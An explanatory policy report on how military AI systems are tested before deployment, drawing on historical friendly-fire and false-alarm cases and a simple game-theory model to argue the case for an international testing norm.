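# Testing military AI before deployment, and making such testing an international norm

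## What testing and evaluation means for military AI

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out how a weapon or command system behaves, and whether that is good enough, before they depend on it. Testing produces data on how the system behaves under stated conditions, such as the results of a set number of launches at a given range and in given weather. Evaluation judges those data against criteria set beforehand. Since about 2020, a number of former officials and researchers, most of them American, have argued that military AI systems need such testing before they enter service, and that states should come to expect it of one another. States need to know what this testing consists of before they can negotiate over it.

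### How an ordinary weapon gets tested

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee's study of the US Air Force, describes how the service traditionally tests new equipment. The programme office, which manages the purchase, writes a master plan with thresholds (the least the service will accept), objectives (what it hopes for), evaluation criteria and the points at which someone must decide whether to continue. In an invented example, the threshold for a new fighter aircraft missile might be 80 hits in 100 shots and the objective 90.

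Developmental testing comes first, alongside design and engineering, to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. The manufacturer and the programme office do most of it, with help from government ranges. For air-delivered weapons, that help comes from the 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. For a missile, they test the seeker and the motor separately, then the hardware and software together, then the whole missile, and compare the results with the contract's requirements.

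In operational testing, typical aircrews fire the missile in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. Evaluators independent of the programme assess whether it accomplishes the mission, whether a normal unit can keep it working and whether it survives an enemy. A missile that fails returns to developmental testing, while one that passes is fielded, meaning that military units receive it for real use. The service later declares an "initial operating capability" and then, often years afterwards, a full one, which permanently ends the missile's testing. A radar goes through the same stages, but its performance is measured by detections and false alarms instead of hits and misses.

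Verification and validation are part of both phases. Verification checks that engineers built the system as specified, and validation checks that the specification suits the system's purpose. A seeker designed for desert heat can pass verification but fail validation for a war at sea. American documents often combine test, evaluation, verification and validation as "TEVV", which is convenient but hides this difference.

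A legal weapons review is separate from test and evaluation. It asks whether a state can use a new weapon lawfully, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires it of the states that joined the protocol. The United States did not join, but its own policy requires such reviews. Lawyers can use test data, but accuracy and lawfulness are separate questions, so a missile that hits every target may still be unlawful in its intended use. The two questions overlap more with AI. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) uses the hypothetical example of software that watches a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Whether the software can help a commander tell civilians from fighters is a legal question that can only be answered by testing it on thousands of ambiguous cases.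 Callahan works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in AI testing, but the argument does not depend on the company's product.

An official decides whether to field the system by weighing the test results against military need, cost and the alternatives, and may accept a system that fell short or refuse one that passed. The main document supporting that decision should be an assurance case, which sets out a claim that the system is acceptable for a given use, the evidence for the claim, and the argument connecting the two. A good test score is only evidence, so the argument must explain why, for example, a good score on last year's desert footage is a reason to expect the system to work in a forest next month.

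### What machine learning changes

Engineers write conventional software as explicit instructions, and a tester can check each instruction against the specification. In machine learning, developers give a model examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. A model trained to recognise tanks has no line of code describing a tank for a tester to check. Its behaviour depends on the examples, so a tester has to examine the training data as well as the model.

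A trained model can work very well on material like its training data and fail on material just outside it. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, describe a target recogniser that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage. Mechanical parts, they note, tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways. A recogniser in fog, however, may keep producing labels without any warning to the operator that they are worthless. This makes a working prototype weaker evidence of readiness. On the US Defense Department's nine-level technology readiness scale, a prototype that works in an operational setting is rated seven, but a model can reach that level and then fail on the first input that differs from what it learned. Browne and Bailey therefore expect some systems to need thousands of simulated sorties, where a physical system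 might need only a few test conditions. The National Academies go further and treat it as certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data.

An investigator can usually find the crack in a broken missile fin, but a neural network that mistakes a bus for a launcher may have no single fault to find. Developers can add examples of buses to the training data and retrain the model, but retraining can change its behaviour on everything else, so testers have to repeat the old trials along with the new ones.

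Frequent retraining also disrupts the traditional testing sequence. The National Academies concluded that a process that clearly separates developmental from operational testing, which had served the Air Force for some 70 years, fails for AI. Models need to be monitored in service, retrained on fresh data from the field and retested, with no clear end point. Aircraft therefore have to record sensor data and send it back in usable form, but units near the front may lack the bandwidth. The mismatch is greater for large commercial models, which change every few months. The Defense Department's strategy of January 2026 calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release, according to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site. According to the same article, a single security authorisation for a government network takes twelve to eighteen months.

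Testers also need to consider operators earlier for an AI system than for a missile, where much of that work could wait for the operational phase. People can trust a machine too much or too little, depending partly on how it presents its output. The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming in developmental testing, and calls for the results to shape how units plan to use the system.

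### Four kinds of military AI

The most familiar kind is object recognition software, which finds and labels things in images, video or other sensor data. The US example is Project Maven, which began in 2017. The department's chief digital and AI officer recalls that analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and that Maven's models flagged objects of interest for them (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). This kind is the easiest to score because a tester can compare each label with what was really there.

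Autonomous movement and weapons are harder to test. The software steers a vehicle or, in an autonomous weapon system, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator once activated. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine. Basic autonomy can mean holding course towards a vehicle the pilot picked. A drone that picks the vehicle itself does far more and needs far more testing.

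A decision-support system recommends targets, plans or assessments to a person who makes the decision. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is now the best-known example. Manson (2026) reported in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that it draws on more than 150 data sources. Accuracy alone does not determine whether such a system works, because the outcome also depends on what the person does with the recommendation.

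AI agents, the last type of system, are built on an AI model and use tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. An early error can affect every later step. Stanley reports that the department has deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its internal platform for commercial models. His examples are searches of the US Code and guidance on the law of armed conflict. These sound closer to answering questions than to carrying out long tasks, so the figure probably overstates how much the agents act independently.

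Real products mix these kinds. The Maven Smart System combines recognition with decision support and, by Manson's account, has large language models installed on it. A buyer may not know which parts of a system use AI. CNAS calls this "hidden AI" and wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose it. It is safer to plan a test from a list of what each component does than from the product's name.

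### The scale of use: Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, shows how much the US military now relies on decision-support software, though the public figures should be read with some care.

The count of targets is reliable. At a briefing on 2 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a figure of more than 1,000 for the first 24 hours and counted Israel's strikes separately. The briefing is recorded in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, published by the Department of War (a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025). In the second week Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), put the total above 5,500, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).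 CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 for 28 March and more than 13,000 in its 6 April edition, or about 340 a day over 38 days. Press accounts sometimes give totals too early. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 at the one-month mark, about a week too soon.

It is much less clear how much of this AI did. Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had "enabled" strikes on upwards of 13,000 targets. But that is the total for the whole campaign, so it cannot be a count of targets that software proposed. Stanley also runs the office that provides both systems. Central Command's spokesman described a narrower role to Manson, saying that AI did the initial screening of incoming data and human analysts did the higher-level analysis and verification. Cooper said in March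 that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), a transcript, records Cooper saying in April that humans were "always in the loop".

War on the Rocks goes further, claiming that Central Command used Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Caine's figure was for targets struck, and his prepared remarks did not mention AI. The evidence for Claude's role comes from Manson's unnamed sources and similar press reports. The official record does support the claim that an AI-enabled platform with over 50,000 users was used daily in a campaign of more than 13,000 targets. None of these officials said how many targets began as a software recommendation, how often analysts rejected one, or how often the software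 was wrong.

An evaluator would want those numbers. Stanley wrote that the question now was "not whether it works" but how to scale it up. A strike count does not support that conclusion, because it measures output, not whether the targets were the right ones. The limited evidence on quality is not reassuring. In the latest public results, from 2024, Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Somalia was an earlier and much smaller campaign, so this finding provides little direct evidence about Iran, but it does suggest that militaries can use a system heavily long before they have proof that it works.

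### From good practice to a proposed norm

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not a treaty requires it. Unlike a treaty, it may have no text, list of parties or start date. Norms grow out of what states do, say and criticise in others. A state that ignores a norm is less likely to face a court case than to damage its reputation or prompt its rivals to ignore it too. Both a treaty and a norm can support the same conduct. For example, legal weapons review is a treaty duty for the parties to Additional Protocol I and a matter of national policy for the United States.

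A testing norm would be the expectation that no state fields an AI-enabled weapon or command system before tests have shown how it behaves within its operating limits. These limits are the stated tasks, places, weather, targets and enemy actions that the system is meant to handle.

The idea began with a 2020 report on the Pentagon's testing by Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser, and their colleague Gabrielle Chefitz. Its main argument, according to *Building Trust Through Testing*, a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that hosted the launch, was that better testing would raise trust in AI systems and so speed up their deployment. This ran against the common view that testing slows deployment. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively* reports that Flournoy argued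 at the launch that AI systems nobody trusts would be of no use to the Pentagon. As CSET presents it, the argument was about American efficiency and would hold even if no other country tested its military AI.

A year later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body, called for international standards on testing in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It argued that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human has authorised their use. It judged American procedures good enough to ensure this, but saw little evidence that competitors had equally rigorous ones. It therefore considered a global ban a mistake, though it warned that unchecked use of such weapons could cause unintended escalation. It recommended that the United States agree standards for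 development, testing and use with its allies, which would "set important norms", and press the need for rigorous testing in talks with Russia and China. The commission conceded that no one could yet verify compliance with arms control for such weapons, and asked for research into technical means of doing so.

Two of those steps are open to challenge. One is the confidence in American procedures. Only two years later, the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard and repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and rivals are likely to cite that finding when the United States urges them to be rigorous. The other is the premise that testing can make these weapons lawful. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* points out that many in the human rights and arms control community believe fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to comply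 with humanitarian law. People who hold that view will see a testing norm as legitimising weapons that states ought to prohibit.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre also published a report on AI and confidence-building measures in the same year as the commission's report, as Scharre mentioned at an event that CNAS (2021) transcribed. Such measures, which include notifications and hotlines, lower the risk of war by misjudgement. By December 2024, testing had become a subject of track 2 dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without formally speaking for their governments. CNAS (2024) summarised a white paper on how to test civilian and military AI systems. The paper came from a series of meetings, and earlier ones had included Americans, Chinese and Russians.

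## What accidents with automated weapons have cost

Much of the argument for testing military AI before deployment rests on accidents with older automation. The best-known are the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the American cruiser that destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Soviet satellite system that falsely reported a missile attack in 1983. None of these systems used machine learning, so the accidents cannot show how a trained model fails. But operators of military AI can face the same problem as the operators in these cases, who had minutes or less to judge information that was wrong or that they misread. The Patriot case also shows that a test can find a fault years before it kills anyone.

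### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies each track as an aircraft or a type of missile, and a crew supervises the firing. The Army first fielded it in the 1980s to defend against aircraft, but used it mainly against ballistic missiles after the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

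On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired, and both airmen died. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the British inquiry. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of how the system and its operators worked together, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and the American witness statements.

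The inquiry found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.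 If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The British account is more useful to a tester because transponders fail in every air force, and a defence system that shoots down any friendly aircraft with a broken one is itself flawed.

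Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. One Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to the inquiry summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

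The inquiry's summary did not explain how so many people took an aircraft for a much faster missile. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, has suggested that interference between nearby batteries created false targets, according to MIT Technology Review. The summary neither confirms this nor rules it out. If he is right, the second battery's report added no evidence, because both radars were making the same error for the same reason. Similarly, two AI recognisers trained on the same images may well agree with each other and both be wrong.

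### The tests had already found it

The Army had already run tests that revealed much of what went wrong. Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of reports and found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and operator training did not include the information. The Defense Science Board wrote that many training exercises had shown the same poor IFF performance, and that it remained "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support for a robust fix. A former Pentagon test director said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had shown friend-or-foe problems since the early 1990s.

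The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's misclassifications, but Hawley found that no test had ever checked this. Such a test would have been fairly cheap. Testers could have put an ordinary crew in the van, cut its link to headquarters, and flown or simulated a friendly aircraft descending towards it with a dead transponder. They would then have repeated this among many harmless tracks, because a crew that faces mostly hostile targets on a test range learns to expect them. Harmless tracks were far more common in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

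The Army tested a revised version in 2006, with new software and a larger command team. Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, reports that friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for, but Hawley says these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units. His office specialises in human performance, which gave him a professional stake in the issue, but he also criticises his own community, which he says missed the problem for two decades.

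Making the system slower to fire would also have carried risks. In 1991, a software fault prevented a Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia from stopping an Iraqi missile that killed 28 people (The Register, 2004). Testers therefore have to measure both mistaken firings and failures to fire.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

The Vincennes was a US Navy cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft and ships at once. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. The flight lasted seven minutes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed them from the ship's data tapes (times are GMT):

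- **06:47** Aegis detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet.
- **06:49** The ship began radio warnings. The airliner never answered.
- **06:50** An operator picked up a momentary military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and reported an F-14.
- **06:51** The ship told its superiors that it meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away.
- **06:52** The aircraft reached 20 miles. The captain, William Rogers, held fire.
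- **06:53** A sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing.
- **06:54** Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

All 290 people on board died. The tapes showed a normal commercial flight, climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The sensors had collected accurate data, so this accident differs from the Patriot shootdowns, where the computer itself misclassified the aircraft.

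The false F-14 report probably arose because the equipment for querying an aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) did not automatically follow the aircraft. The operator had to set a range gate, a window of distance from which the system accepted replies, and had set it on the Bandar Abbas area. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried in a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there, but the investigators could not confirm this.

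The altitude error is harder to explain, because the sailor's own console showed the right figure. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that he had accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run and so perceived what an attack run would look like. The officer advising the captain did not check the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens the captain used could not display altitude in real time. Rogers knew of the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision, while also directing a gun battle.

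Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft was close, silent and heading straight for the ship. The head of Central Command wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Both judged that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told. The chairman mainly blamed Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American archive of diplomatic history, describes the Vincennes as pursuing the gunboats in Iranian territorial waters, which weakens the case for blaming Iran.

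Aegis would have passed a test of the system alone. A useful test would have put the Vincennes crew, in its actual watch arrangement, through a simulated boat attack while an airliner climbed out of a shared airfield and one false military code appeared. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a different seat, and the inexperienced replacement could not provide the usual double check. The head of Central Command recommended something close to this test, with battle simulations that measured human performance and stress. The Army apparently did not learn from the Navy's experience. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the Patriot human-factors documents, although specialists had discussed the case widely.

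The Navy has since repeated part of the error. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea, the U.S. Navy confirmed. The jet had been mistaken for a Houthi anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's staff first saw signs of trouble when its legal officer noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss, and a near miss with a second jet, to many causes, some of them systemic.

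### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

The third case caused no deaths, because Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not believe the machine's warning. It is also the least well documented. The Soviet Union published no inquiry, and the usual account relies heavily on what Petrov and a retired commander said in the 1990s and later.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new network of early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Such missiles take about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and his report would influence their response. Ground radars could not yet check the warning, because missiles that far away would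 still have been below their horizon. Petrov had doubts about the new system and thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm, and no missiles came.

The generally accepted explanation is that the satellite's sensor registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flame of a rocket engine. Developers could have tested for this by recording the satellites' view of the American missile fields over a full year without launches and counting how many false launches the software reported. A trial of a few weeks in summer might have missed the problem, because it depended on the positions of the sun and the satellite.

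This story is weak evidence that a human in the loop is enough, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The Patriot crews and the crew of the Vincennes were also human, and we can infer little from one officer's scepticism about what the next officer on the rota would have done. Experiments on automation bias provide better evidence. Even an accurate sensor can cause a false alarm if it detects a real launch that isn't an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records five false alarms by US Space Command in the last week of December 1990, three of which came from real Iraqi missile launches that turned out to be tests.

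### Faults found in trials

Recent failures of systems with more autonomy have mostly become public through leaks from trials. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck during a US Navy test off California. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters's sources blamed both software failures and human error. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, an American defence company, had failed in another Navy test that May.

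A fault found in a test, however embarrassing, is different from an accident in use. Trials are meant to find faults, and when a boat stalls off California, its engineers learn something they would otherwise have learned in a war. If the press and Congress treat every failed trial as a scandal, programme managers will design trials that cannot fail. The capsized boat, unlike the stalled one, put a person in danger, so its failure was also an accident. Finding a fault has no value unless someone fixes it, as the Patriot tests showed.

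### What the public record cannot show

The accident rate in these cases depends on what the accidents are divided by. In 2003, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements were friendly fire. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the same two shootdowns also come to about one per 20,000 sorties. The first rate matters to a commander deciding whether to trust a crew's decision to fire, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to worry about friendly fire. Both rates are correct, but neither is precise. If the 11 engagements were independent trials, which they were not quite, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the first rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

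The known cases are not a fair sample, because governments could hardly hide the loss of an airliner or an ally's jet but can much more easily keep near misses quiet. The Register quotes a reporter with a Patriot unit who saw a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Nobody has published a count of such incidents. The United States and Britain also publish more than most governments, so a list of known accidents reflects which governments hold open inquiries more than whose weapons are safe. Even these two governments release information slowly and selectively. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, from the British Parliament, lists an inquiry into one British tank firing on another that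 took 28 months.

Public databases carry over these gaps and add errors. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* calls Patriot an AI system and names the Navy as its operator, although the Army fired it. A researcher who counted the database's entries would overstate what is known about AI.

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, requires the same care. The US military used the Maven Smart System heavily in that campaign, so AI may have had a part in the strike, but heavy use across a campaign is not evidence about one target. To establish that AI had a role, an investigation would have to show where the target came from, whether a model labelled or ranked it, how old the underlying data were, and who checked the result. Without such findings, the strike is not evidence for or against AI targeting, so it is left out of the table below.

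### Who bore the costs

Most of the people killed in these cases were not intended targets. The adversary's armed forces lost almost nothing, although Iran as a country suffered heavily because most of the passengers on Flight 655 were Iranian. Who was harmed matters to the argument that states share an interest in avoiding accidents, because a state may care much less about harm to others.

The harm to a programme is harder to measure. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had named avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns. A weapon that its own side's pilots fear is less valuable, even if it hits every missile, as Patriot probably did in Iraq. In the worst case, the buyer withdraws the system. Hawley gives the civilian example of an automated air traffic control system. The US aviation authority had spent more than $3.5 billion on it before controllers' reluctance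 and poor test results stopped it.

| Case | Own forces | Allies | Civilians | Adversary | The programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | No losses | Two airmen and an aircraft | None | None | Official call for more operator control |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | One pilot and an aircraft | None | None | None | Same call; pilots' trust already low |
| Vincennes, 1988 | No losses | None known | 290 dead | An Iranian airliner; most of the dead were Iranian | Recommended changes to displays and training |
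| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | No losses | None | None, but a nuclear war would have killed millions | None, with the same risk | Doubts about a new warning system |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | One aircraft; captain relieved of command | None | None | None | Navy-wide review of practices urged |
| Drone-boat trials, 2025 | Damaged boats; one boat captain thrown overboard | None | None known | None | Software contract paused |

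## When states gain from testing, and when they gain from rushing

The case for a testing norm between rivals is that accidents harm both sides. An unreliable weapon harms the state that owns it, as the Patriot missile system did when it killed coalition aircrew and left pilots afraid of their own side's batteries. A misfire can also start or widen a war that neither government wants. If that is right, testing protects both a government and its rival, so governments should need little persuading to do it. But a government that accepts this can still field a weapon early because it fears being the only one to wait or sees a chance to get ahead.

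### The shared interest in avoiding accidents

In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Horowitz and Scharre base their proposals on every country's interest in preventing inadvertent war. They use the Cold War as a precedent. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that they might go to war, but neither wanted to do so by accident or misunderstanding.

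Autonomous weapons make such accidents more likely. A ship's captain can follow a vague order, such as to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous boat can only follow its programming, even in situations its programmers did not foresee. If it fires on a foreign patrol, the other government may not know whether the shot was a fault or a deliberate signal. If the boat is out of radio contact, its owner cannot recall it after a ceasefire.

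Testing helps with only some of this. Trials can show how often the boat fires on the wrong vessel, and engineers can then try to lower that rate, but trials can't help the other government interpret a shot or restore a lost radio link. There is also less evidence that misfires start wars than that they hurt the weapon's owner. None of the accidents in the previous section started a war, so the claim that one could rests on near misses and reasoning about what might have happened.

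### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's military investment makes other states feel less secure, so they invest more in response. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article by scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, says this is more likely when attacking seems to have the advantage over defending, and when outsiders cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Military AI can meet both conditions. Outsiders cannot see a drone's software, and an estimate of what it can do may soon be out of date. If governments believe that weapons working at machine speed will beat slower ones, they will think it dangerous to strike second.

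Testing is an obvious thing for a state in a hurry to cut, because it takes time and rivals cannot see whether it was done. CNAS warns of a "race to the bottom" in which countries deploy poorly tested systems because they fear that others will deploy first. Such pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. *Just preparation for war* concludes that a state has a duty to test its own weapons rigorously and a second duty to develop them in ways that don't frighten others into skipping their tests. A government that boasts of a decisive advantage, or declares an "AI arms race", neglects the second duty even if its own testing is excellent.

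Ambition, as well as fear, may lead states to rush. In a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that China and the United States face something worse than a security dilemma. He writes that both hope the new technology will bring changes in their favour, rather than merely wanting to preserve the status quo, and that they could therefore "win the race but lose security". This matters for a testing norm because evidence that a rival is testing, which reassures a frightened government, shows an ambitious one that it has time to get ahead.

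### A two-state game

A small game makes this more precise. Two states each choose between testing a new weapon fully and fielding it early. If both test, neither gains on the other and each scores 0. The remaining scores depend on four quantities:

- **b** is the benefit of fielding early while the other side is still testing.
- **L** is the loss from being the only side that tests.
- **c** is the accident cost that an early fielder should expect to bear itself. A 10 per cent chance of an accident that costs 20, for example, gives c = 2.
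- **s** is the escalation cost that each early fielder puts on both sides, so two early fielders cost each side 2s.

One state's scores are then as follows, and its rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival tests | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests** | 0 | −L − s |
| **State fields early** | b − c − s | −c − 2s |

We hold c and s at 2 and vary the benefit of being early and the loss from being late. All the figures are invented for illustration.

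| b | L | Early fielder, if alone | Tester, if alone | Each, if both rush | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −5 | −6 | Each tests whatever the other does |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | −8 | −6 | Each tests only if it trusts the other to test |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | −8 | −6 | Both rush and both end worse off |

When b and L are both 3 and the rival tests, a state scores 0 by testing and −1 by rushing. If the rival rushes, the state scores −5 by testing and −6 by rushing. Testing is better either way, so the state can decide without knowing what its rival is doing.

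When L rises to 6, the best reply to a rival that tests is still to test. But a lone tester now scores −8, so the best reply to a rival that rushes is to rush and score −6. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both sides testing or both rushing, because in either case neither side gains by changing course alone. This is a pure security dilemma, since each side's only reason to rush is fear that the other will.

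When b is also 6, a state that fields early while its rival tests scores 2, more than the 0 it would get by testing. Rushing is now better whatever the rival does, so both states rush and score −6, though both would have scored 0 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is closer to the rivalry that Qi describes.

One rule covers all three results. A state gains from rushing against a rival that tests if b is greater than c + s, and against a rival that rushes if L is greater than c + s. Here c + s is 4. The s in the rule is the escalation harm that a state's own haste brings on itself. The rule leaves out the equal harm to its rival, so both governments can agree that accidents are terrible for everyone and still rush.

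The rule also shows why it matters whether leaders know the true accident cost. Suppose b and L are both 3 and the true c is 2, but officials who have done little testing believe c is 0.5. They compare 3 with 2.5 instead of 4, and both sides rush when both would have gained by testing. A government learns its own c largely by testing, so one that has tested little may not realise it should test more.

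### What a norm can change

When b and L are both 3, states already have reason to test, so a norm should be easy to agree on but would add little incentive. States may still test badly or misjudge how much harm an accident would do, and shared methods and accident data would help with that.

A norm can have the most effect in the assurance game. With b = 3 and L = 6, a state does better by testing if it thinks the chance that its rival will test is above two thirds. If L, the loss from being left behind, is 12 instead of 6, the required chance rises to eight ninths. Anything that makes a state more confident that its rival will test can therefore change its behaviour, even if the payoffs stay the same. But a state that mistakenly trusts its rival, and tests while the rival secretly rushes, scores −8, which is worse than if both had rushed. CNAS sees this as a particular concern for democracies,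 which are often more likely to comply with the agreements they sign.

Reassurance fails in the prisoner's dilemma because a government certain that its rival would test would still score 2 by rushing and 0 by testing. A norm then has to change the payoffs. With b and L both 6, a penalty worth more than 2 for fielding an untested weapon would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. Allies might refuse to operate alongside the weapon, for example, or a legislature might cut its funding. A reward for testing would work equally well. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a bargain of this type, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself if both sides prefer it to a race.

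Repetition can also favor testing. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each would answer a breach by rushing from then on. A state that breached would gain 2 once and lose 6 in every later year. Testing is then the better choice for any government that values each year at more than a quarter of the year before, which is an easy condition to meet. But the calculation assumes that the rival notices the breach at once, and a skipped software test is very hard to detect from abroad. It also assumes that an early lead is worth only one year's advantage. If that lead could decide a war, there might be no later years in which to punish the breach.

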